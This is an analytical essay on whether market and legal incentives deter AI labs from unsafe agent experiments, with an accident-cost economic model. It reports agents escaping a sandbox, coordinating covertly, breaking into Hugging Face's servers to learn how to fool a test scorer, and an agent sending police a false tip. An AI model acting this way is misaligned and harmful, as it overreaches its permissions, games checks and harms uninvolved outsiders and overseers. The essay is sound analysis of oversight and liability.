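# Does Commercial Self-Interest Deter AI Labs from Unsafe Agent Experiments?

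## The claim that self-interest is enough, and the terms it needs

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs test their models internally before selling them, and much of this testing now involves agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking many actions themselves, such as running code or using online services. An agent experiment is a training run, evaluation or internal trial in which a lab lets an agent act, before or apart from selling it to customers.

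An agent under test may have fewer safeguards than the finished product. A lab that wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network learns little from a version that refuses to try, so testers sometimes turn the refusals off. They rely instead on a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from the internet and other people's machines. When a sandbox fails, the agent can harm outsiders, meaning people or firms that neither joined the experiment nor agreed to it.

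Agents reached outsiders several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds a May incident at RubyGems, a public code repository, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that neither effort had much effect, since the agent left fields blank on the visa forms and the tip was marked as spam. But Anthropic did not tell the governments concerned until months later, apparently because it had only just found the events in its logs.

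These incidents have widened an older argument about who is responsible for the damage AI does. The argument now includes harm during testing and before commercial deployment, as Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. One position is that governments need to do little or nothing new about experiments, because a lab whose agent breaks into another company loses money, customers and standing, and so already has every reason to prevent the next break-in.

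It matters whether self-interest is enough, because in most places safety now depends mainly on the labs' own motives. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. In late September, the leading labs signed a 308-word voluntary safety pact in Washington that commits them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026).

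### The terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A householder who burns leaves saves the price of having them carted away, but the smoke gets into the neighbours' washing. Even a householder who means no harm will burn too many leaves, because the washing belongs to someone else. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* describes the last quarter century of Big Tech as a story of externalities that nobody properly accounted for.

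The internalised share, *s*, is the fraction of the total harm from an accident that the lab itself ends up bearing. If an agent does $10 million of damage in total and the lab is left $2 million worse off through repairs, lost business and payments to victims, then *s* is 0.2 and outsiders bear the other $8 million. When *s* is 1, the lab bears all the harm and there is no externality. The lower *s* is, the less precaution a profit-seeking lab has reason to take. Precaution here means anything the lab spends or forgoes to make an accident less likely, including delay.

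Two kinds of law can change the lab's behaviour. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders the lab to pay. Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs and requires safeguards, tests, reports or permits. Restaurants are subject to both, since a hygiene inspector visits whether or not anyone has fallen ill, and a customer with food poisoning can sue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, repeats a quip by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn adds that California's 2025 law on frontier AI has made this less true in that state, though it still holds at the federal level.

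### Three versions of the claim

People who say that self-interest is enough differ in how much law they take for granted. There are three versions:

- Markets alone: the loss of customers, investors and reputation would make labs careful enough even if no court could touch them.
- Markets plus existing law: those losses suffice together with the statutes and precedents already in force on hacking, trespass, negligence and defective products. (Negligence is legal responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.)
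- Markets plus clear liability: those losses suffice once legislators or courts have made it plain that a lab pays for what its agents do.

Few, if any, of the people who led the 2026 debate openly argued that markets alone are enough. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, can sound as if he believes it. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* took its headline from an interview in which Sacks also said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." But Sacks also invoked the courts that week. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed in the same post that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. The founders and investors whom ABC News found celebrating the White House's hands-off policy talked mainly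 about profits and did not explain why the threat of a damaged reputation would make labs keep their agents contained.

The markets-alone version still matters because the other two depend on it. When a victim does not or cannot sue, market losses are the only deterrent left.

Sacks's considered view is that the labs should be governed by markets and existing law. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the labs to slow down and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate. Sacks answered that they were already free to slow down, and told them, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarizes his reasoning as the claim that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs, so an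 approval regime would add nothing they need. But Sacks does accept some further oversight. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview, reports that he agrees with Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that labs face civil and even criminal suits over unsafe technology, and that he welcomes some transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors are truly independent of the labs. A compulsory audit would still be ex ante regulation, though it would stop short of the body Sacks rejects, one that must approve a model first.

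The views of Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, carry particular weight because OpenAI's agents broke into his company. Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, reports that Delangue argued in September that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI, though Hugging Face had decided not to sue under them. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that six weeks earlier he had called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, but refused to endorse a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model that had slipped out of control. Together, the two statements amount to trust in existing law, provided that it is supplemented by a duty to report attacks publicly.

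David Pearce, a former legislative coordinator for Louisiana regulators, makes the bluntest case for relying on existing law in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense?* (2026). He calls the break-in a trespass and says OpenAI is already liable for it under statute and "a long train of judicial precedent". Even if the agents stole and damaged nothing, he argues, OpenAI owes Hugging Face the cost of its internal investigation. He also criticizes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose openness to regulation he reads as an attempt to keep out competitors.

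Trespass and negligence fit agent experiments better than product liability, which developed around things companies sell. An agent under test is not yet for sale. The same difficulty may arise in Europe, where from 9 December 2026 standalone software counts as a product under strict liability, meaning a company is legally responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. Axios says the directive behind this change makes it easier to win compensation for defective *commercial* AI software. The European Union has meanwhile withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir.

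The third version, markets plus clear liability, responds to gaps like these. Its most senior advocate is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in a September interview with CNBC, Bessent refused to give the labs a "liability shield", said they "need to take responsibility for themselves" and blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face incident. A post on X, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declares OpenAI management personally responsible* (NIK, 2026), quotes him going further and calling the liability of creators "the best way to guarantee safety". The post is weak evidence for his exact words, but the idea is consistent with the rest of the interview.

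Refusing a liability shield leaves the law unchanged, so on that evidence alone Bessent could share Sacks's view. By October the administration had gone further. 新浪网's *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes an attempt to secure AI safety through legal responsibility, with Bessent among those who want developers to bear the financial cost. According to the report, the dispute is over whether the company that built a runaway model or the customer who deployed it should pay. That question mostly doesn't arise in an agent experiment, because the lab both builds and uses the model.

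In *The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026), *Wall Street Journal* columnist Andy Kessler argues for liability over rules. The line above the column reads, "Liability is much more effective than regulation at pushing companies to be safe." He cites BMW and Mercedes, which won German approval in 2024 for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused it in favour of one that keeps the driver ready to take over. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared the courts, which would probably blame the carmaker for a crash under the first system and the driver for a crash under the second. This is his inference, and it contradicts the companies' own account. If he is right, the prospect of liability changed what two large firms were willing to put on the road before any court had ruled.

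Existing law left liability for AI harms unclear even before the 2026 incidents. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a new federal right for anyone harmed by AI to go to court: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman replied that people surely could already, under plenty of other laws. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew which laws applied. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two labs backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes in April 2026, which suggests that they do not consider the question settled either.

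Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, returns to that exchange and complains that people on the libertarian right often make a sound case for liability, then treat it as a case against regulation. Marcus points out that aviation has both. Marcus also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who observed that clear liability requires either new laws for AI or a working method of applying the old ones. This version of the claim therefore can't come true until someone legislates or litigates.

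### The chain behind the claim

Few people deny that a lab suffers when its agent attacks an outsider. They disagree about whether that is enough to deter unsafe experiments, and the case that it is enough is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year and preparing to sell shares to the public, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. It therefore has a great deal to lose from a serious incident. It also sells its agents, so customers may judge the product by a break-in during a test. Labs do react to incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. But the pause came too late to protect Hugging Face, and fear of further losses was at most part of the reason for it, since OpenAI also cited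 the "critical" cybersecurity risks of Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack.

For self-interest to prevent the accident, four conditions have to hold. The accident must cost the lab enough once the facts are known, somebody must discover it, somebody must trace it to the lab, and the people who decide how to run the experiment must weigh the loss when they decide.

These factors multiply, so moderate weakness in each produces a weak deterrent overall. Suppose the lab would bear 80% of the harm from the $10 million accident if caught, that half of such accidents come to light, and that investigators can tie half of those to the lab. Assume for simplicity that an untraced accident costs the lab nothing. The average share of the harm the lab bears, *s*, is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. If managers give that loss only half the weight it deserves, because their own rewards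 depend on shipping the next model, the lab acts as though *s* were 0.1 and treats a $10 million accident as a $1 million loss. The figures are invented, but each represents a quantity that can be estimated from evidence.

Evidence of the cost to the lab includes what earlier software failures cost the firms responsible, whether customers and investors left, and what victims recovered. For discovery, the evidence is how many incidents surface, how long they take to surface and who finds them. Anthropic's visa forms went unnoticed for months, and LawAI treats the RubyGems and Australian cases as signs of under-reporting. Tracing is easy to overlook because it seems automatic in the familiar examples. Kessler's crashed car carries its maker's badge, whereas an intruding agent may leave little more than an unfamiliar address in a server's records.

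When one of the conditions that self-interest depends on is weak, fixing it may not require a licensing agency. Delangue's reporting duty would make incidents easier to discover without changing the rest of the law, and a strict-liability statute would make labs pay more for the harm they cause without telling them how to build a sandbox. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* goes further, citing the Hugging Face break-in to call for mandatory tests, independent audits and regulators with the power to withdraw a dangerous system. The break-in shows that self-interest failed once, but not how often it succeeds or which condition was missing.

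Whether the people in charge weigh the loss is the hardest of the four terms to observe from outside. Kahn relays an Axios report, which cited no specific sources, that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun planning for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe, and that top people in the field think a major incident is inevitable. If the report is right, they expect the loss. They are also short of time. Robinson told the Associated Press that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", and every week of extra precaution uses up some of that time.

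## The OpenAI test that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented for an agent experiment that harmed outsiders. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two independent research groups published accounts of it. Together they give a fairly detailed picture of how careful OpenAI was beforehand, how the accident harmed each side and what OpenAI changed afterwards.

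### The test and the early warnings

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a security flaw in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI explains in its technical report of August 26 that it runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need before release. It therefore ran ExploitGym without its classifiers, the filters that stop its commercial models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. According to the Hugging Face timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved.

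The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

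Each agent was meant to work alone. But in May, during training, some began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and by May 26 some had got past the network isolation and reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A second warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the notes to help them move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff then decided the test did not need to stop.

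On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage of the internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls. OpenAI told the software's supplier about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realize that the agents had been communicating on a large scale, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May and June.

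The people running the experiment could not weigh the possible loss properly because they lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI accepts some of the blame. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have".

### The break-in and the admission

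By July 8 the agents had regained internet access. On July 10 one of them found login credentials that 14 Hugging Face accounts had exposed publicly, and shared them with the others. On July 11 the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's live servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

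METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of AI, reviewed the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board and found that about 700 of them later joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In its summary, OpenAI quotes the written reasoning of several agents that saw the board but declined to take part, calling the activity unethical.

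Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood say instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer checked whether an answer was legitimate, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

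OpenAI therefore gained nothing from the harm itself, not even a better test result, whereas the householder who burns leaves at least gets rid of them. OpenAI had, however, saved the cost of supervising the test more closely.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken in, and said it did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the attack to the FBI, according to Fortune (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

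On July 19, OpenAI received its first useful alert, about agents in an ongoing ExploitGym run that were breaking into the company's own research systems. OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test about five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack and replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in.

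OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21, nine days after the agents gained administrator access to Hugging Face. Delangue said that day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That credit seems generous given the later timeline, which shows that Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days before the alert and that the alert did not indicate a link to Hugging Face.

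On July 28 OpenAI said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On August 5 two employees described the message board at the Black Hat security conference. The technical report and the METR and Redwood review came out on August 26. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes only from OpenAI. That account is probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes. But Forlini notes that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how carefully it had set up the test.

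### What the accident cost each side

No published total exists for either company's losses, and the table below gives a monetary figure for only one item. The entries for outsiders draw on Hugging Face's accounts, OpenAI's technical report and iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. The entries for OpenAI come from its own publications and Axios, and the estimate of computing costs comes from *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

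| Cost | Hugging Face and other outsiders | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, with outside forensic specialists. No money figure. | 3 million hours of GPU (AI chip) time, worth about $4 million to $15 million. No money figure for staff or outside advisers. |
| Repairs | Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. No money figure. | OpenAI began rebuilding a research cluster, a database and storage systems. No money figure. |
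| Exposed information | Agents opened five customer datasets, copied private code and took credentials for databases, cloud services and staff messaging. | Agents read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. |
| Disruption | Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. Agents took over one outside company's test application and used another user's storage account. No money figure. | OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security work. No money figure. |
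| Legal exposure | None reported. | The Alabama attorney general sent a subpoena, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. No money figure. |

The rebuilding at Hugging Face took longer than expected because the agents had scattered harmless test code around the network that looked very much like real attack tools. When responders could not tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system anyway. iTnews takes these details from the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association of security professionals. Hugging Face had to do all this work, which would not show up as stolen money or lost customers.

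The exposed data seems to have been limited. In the timeline that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says the five customer datasets appeared to be related to the cybersecurity tests, and the only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches. But OpenAI found that the agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have seen it.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. Delangue wanted it for cyber defence across the Hugging Face community, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, so the figure doesn't measure Hugging Face's losses either.

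The only dollar figure for OpenAI's side is also rough. Three infrastructure experts gave Forlini the range, which works out at between $1.33 and $5 an hour depending on the chips, and Forlini's best guess is around $7 million. OpenAI may have spent no extra money if it took the chips from its research budget. It would still have lost some research progress, because the chips could not do research at the same time, but nobody outside the company can put a dollar value on that loss.

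The internalised share, *s*, can't be calculated by dividing OpenAI's column by the total, because some figures are missing and OpenAI's column mixes different kinds of items. Investigating the attack and rebuilding the damaged cluster are losses from the accident, while better monitoring of future tests is a precaution against the next one. The pause in training is partly a response to Astra. OpenAI may well have borne more than half of the total if all of these count as losses, but Hugging Face's share could be as large or larger if only the investigation and repairs count.

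Even if *s* was high in this case, it could be lower in a worse accident. The agents had broad access to Hugging Face but were mostly looking for material about a test. An agent with the same access and a different aim could have deleted customers' work or altered software that other companies rely on. Much of OpenAI's cost came from searching its logs and halting its research, which it would have had to do in either case.

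The figures in this example are invented. If OpenAI lost $20 million and outsiders lost $10 million, *s* would be about 0.67. If the agents had instead destroyed $500 million worth of other people's data and OpenAI's own costs had doubled to $40 million, *s* would fall to about 0.07, unless the victims recovered something from OpenAI. The direction of this change is plausible. The lab's own clean-up costs rise more slowly than the harm to outsiders, so they are a weaker deterrent against the worst accidents.

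### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI already had tools that could have made the attack much less likely. Its commercial products come with written instructions for agents to stay within bounds, software that limits how agents use their tools, and an "auto-review" system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI did not apply these protections to the evaluation. It also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

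After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure the effect of the commercial set-up. OpenAI found that an agent's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold when the agent runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. It also ran auto-review on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

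These findings come from OpenAI's own experiments, some of which it calls preliminary, and "can drop" suggests a good result rather than a typical one. The monitoring estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it. They got one on June 27, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

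Still, the findings raise the question of why OpenAI, if it had safeguards this good, used them to protect its products but not the people its experiments could harm.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI guards against harms that would lose it customers. A product that attacked other companies would reduce OpenAI's sales, so OpenAI pays for software and reviewers to prevent such attacks. An internal test has no customers, and the people most at risk from it do not pay OpenAI for their safety. The theory of externalities would predict this difference in protection.

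OpenAI wrote in its July 21 statement that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because it needed to measure what the models could do at full strength. This is the usual reason for testing without refusals. The argument is that a criminal who steals a model or finds a way around its refusals would not be limited by those safeguards, so testing only the protected version could lead OpenAI to release the model with too little protection.

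Which answer is more convincing depends on the safeguard. OpenAI's explanation is convincing for the classifiers, which are designed to block the kind of work that ExploitGym asks for. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers as unsafe, so a test with the classifiers on would have measured the classifiers rather than the agents' abilities.

The written instructions are a harder case. An instruction to stay in bounds need not spoil the test, because an agent could in principle attack its assigned target with full force while leaving everyone else's computers alone. But the instruction might make the agent more cautious in general, and a real attacker would leave it out. OpenAI published the drop in break-ins but not the agents' scores on legitimate tasks with and without the commercial set-up, which could have settled the matter. If those scores hardly changed,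 the case for leaving out the instructions to get an accurate measurement would be weak.

The explanation does not hold for monitoring, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human does not make the agent any worse at finding security flaws. OpenAI could have measured the agent's full capability and watched it closely at the same time. Delangue told Forlini that this kind of checking "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". Reuters, as relayed by Fortune, also reported at least one other case of disconnected monitoring.

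OpenAI gives a different reason for the gap in monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's internal use of models and its most advanced training runs. Both give a powerful model access to sensitive systems and to networks inside or outside the company. The evaluation was supposed to be sealed off, so it presumably looked safer.

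This complicates the idea that OpenAI directed its protections to paying customers, since nobody pays OpenAI for the coding agents its own engineers use. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI protected its customers and its own code and systems. Outsiders were the least protected on either description, which fits the externality account. But the same would be true if OpenAI had simply overestimated its sandbox, and the record does not clearly show whether the company cared too little or made an honest mistake.

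The attack on OpenAI's own systems is some evidence that the company misjudged the risk. The same unwatched agents took over part of its cloud infrastructure and read its secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had a strong selfish reason to prevent that and did not. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused might have misjudged this sandbox in the same way, though it would have had more reason to double-check. Making labs pay for more of the harm they cause therefore addresses only part of what went wrong in July. The rest was a failure to understand what the agents could do and to pass warnings to the right people.

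### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's response after it learned of the break-in is the best evidence that commercial self-interest deters unsafe experiments. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, and the next day it blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. It also stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then allowed projects to restart one by one as they met new security requirements.

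The broader changes fall into four groups:

- **Isolation:** High-risk tests must run in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network control, so that one failure should no longer be enough to let an agent out.
- **Monitoring:** OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
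- **Response:** The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If they cannot rule out a real danger within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run.
- **Training:** OpenAI is rewarding models for admitting that a task is broken or stopping safely, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

The response rule should reduce the wait between detecting a serious problem and pausing the run to about an hour, from five and a half hours on July 19. It would also have made the June alert harder to dismiss, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue.

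OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. It also says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in July it described its first emergency controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

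No court had ordered these changes, and the Alabama subpoena arrived about a week after OpenAI announced the pause. The changes are therefore evidence that a lab will make sacrifices for precaution without a regulator requiring it to, sometimes even giving up time, which it values highly. The attack also led Anthropic to search its records, and it found incidents of its own.

But market losses may not have been the only cause of the changes. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, and hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, so there was legal risk from the start. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an unusually strong reason to look trustworthy in August 2026. A lab without a planned share sale might have done less.

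OpenAI was also responding to concerns about its Astra model. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its safety policy committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra. Keeping such a promise may well be in a lab's interest, but it is different from reacting to the consequences of one accident. The attack and the concerns about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

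It is unclear whether the changes will last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports Toner's view, warns that nothing guarantees the labs will take that time. It lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems. It also notes that in February Anthropic weakened a comparable promise to pause.

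Some of the new protections were still plans when OpenAI published its report. For example, it was building a system to shut down a test automatically when on-call staff do not respond. In a wider review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, published in October 2026, METR still found gaps as of July 21, though most of the changes came after that date. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold at the end of August, and the company had not said how much evidence of safe behaviour it would need before starting the run.

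## How much precaution a profit-seeking lab will buy

OpenAI now accepts the extra computing cost of monitoring its agents during tests, which it had not done for ExploitGym. Economists explain choices like these with a simple model of accidents, in which a firm weighs the cost of precaution against the losses it expects. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) traces the model's main results to 1973 work by the economist John Brown.

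### The accident model

Suppose a lab is about to run one experiment. It spends an amount *x* on precaution, including the cost of any delay. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*). This falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, because a sensible lab fixes the cheap and obvious weaknesses first. An accident does total harm *L*, and the lab bears the share *s* of it. The lab therefore chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

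*x* + *p*(*x*) · *s* · *L*

Society, meaning everyone including the lab, bears all of the harm. The best choice for society makes a different sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*

The lab goes on spending while an extra dollar of precaution saves it more than a dollar of expected loss, and stops when the saving is exactly a dollar. Calculus gives the stopping point by setting the derivative of each sum to zero. With *p*′(*x*) for the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises (a negative number, since precaution reduces risk), the two conditions are:

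- For the lab: −*p*′(*x*) · *s* · *L* = 1
- For society: −*p*′(*x*) · *L* = 1

The precaution that maximizes a lab's profit differs from the precaution that is best for everyone only because of *s*, the share of the harm that the lab bears. If *s* is 1, a lab that cares only about profit takes exactly the precaution that is best for everyone. If *s* is 0.1, the lab stops at a point where one more dollar would still prevent $10 of expected harm, because it would save only $1 itself.

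### A worked example

In this invented example, *x* is the lab's spending on precaution in millions of dollars, and the risk of an accident is *p*(*x*) = 0.1*e*^(−*x*). The risk is 10% with no precaution, and each extra million removes about 63% of the remaining risk. An accident does $200 million of harm, of which the lab bears $20 million, so its share, *s*, is 0.1.

The lab minimizes its own expected cost when 0.1*e*^(−*x*) × 20 = 1, so it spends about 0.69 and accepts a 5% risk. Society's expected cost is lowest when 0.1*e*^(−*x*) × 200 = 1, which gives spending of about 3.0 and a risk of 0.5%. The lab's choice costs society, including the lab, 0.69 plus 5% of 200, or about 10.7. The best choice for society costs 3.0 plus 0.5% of 200, or about 4.0.

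In this example, the lab accepts a risk equal to one divided by the loss it bears, which is 1/20, or 5%. On the chosen curve, the rate at which the risk falls always equals the risk itself, so the lab's condition reduces to *p* × 20 = 1. Other curves give other formulas, but this one makes it easy to see what happens as the lab's share changes.

| Share the lab bears (*s*) | Lab's loss from an accident | Precaution it buys | Risk it accepts | Expected cost to everyone |
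|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.0 | 0.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 1.6 | 2% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.69 | 5% | 10.7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 20.0 |

The table partly supports relying on self-interest. A lab that bears only half of the harm does almost as well as one that bears all of it, so an imperfect deterrent can be good enough. But when the lab's share is 0.05 or less, the first dollar it spends on precaution saves it no more than a dollar, so it buys none. The July break-in may belong in the upper rows of the table, where the lab bears more of the harm, but a more destructive accident could belong in the lowest.

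Markets can raise the lab's share without lawsuits, but they do so most reliably when the victims are customers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) uses the example of food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and owners keep their kitchens clean even if nobody can sue. If diners know only the average risk, a careful owner cannot charge more for careful cooking, and standards drop. Strangers hurt by a business cannot take their custom elsewhere, however much they know about its risks. Most of the outsiders in an agent experiment are not the lab's customers, so market pressure has to come from customers who mind what the lab did to someone else.

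### Charging the lab, or bargaining with it

The classic remedy for an externality is to charge for it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou collected examples of what he called "incidental uncharged disservices", such as a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits onto the neighbour's fields. He observed that a better contract between buyer and seller cannot prevent this kind of harm, because the harm falls on someone outside the contract. The state can discourage it with a tax. One of his examples was Britain's petrol duty, which made motorists help pay for the roads they wore out.

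In the worked example, a charge of 180 after every accident would raise the lab's loss to the full 200, and the lab would then spend 3.0 on precaution. The charge is liability if it goes to the victims and a tax if it goes to the treasury. The government could instead charge the lab for the expected harm to outsiders before each experiment. This tax would be 9.0 at a risk of 5% and 0.9 at a risk of 0.5%, so the lab would save 8.1 in tax by spending another 2.3 on safety. Both methods produce the same precaution in theory, but setting the advance tax requires knowing *p*(*x*), while a court that charges after an accident only has to measure the harm.

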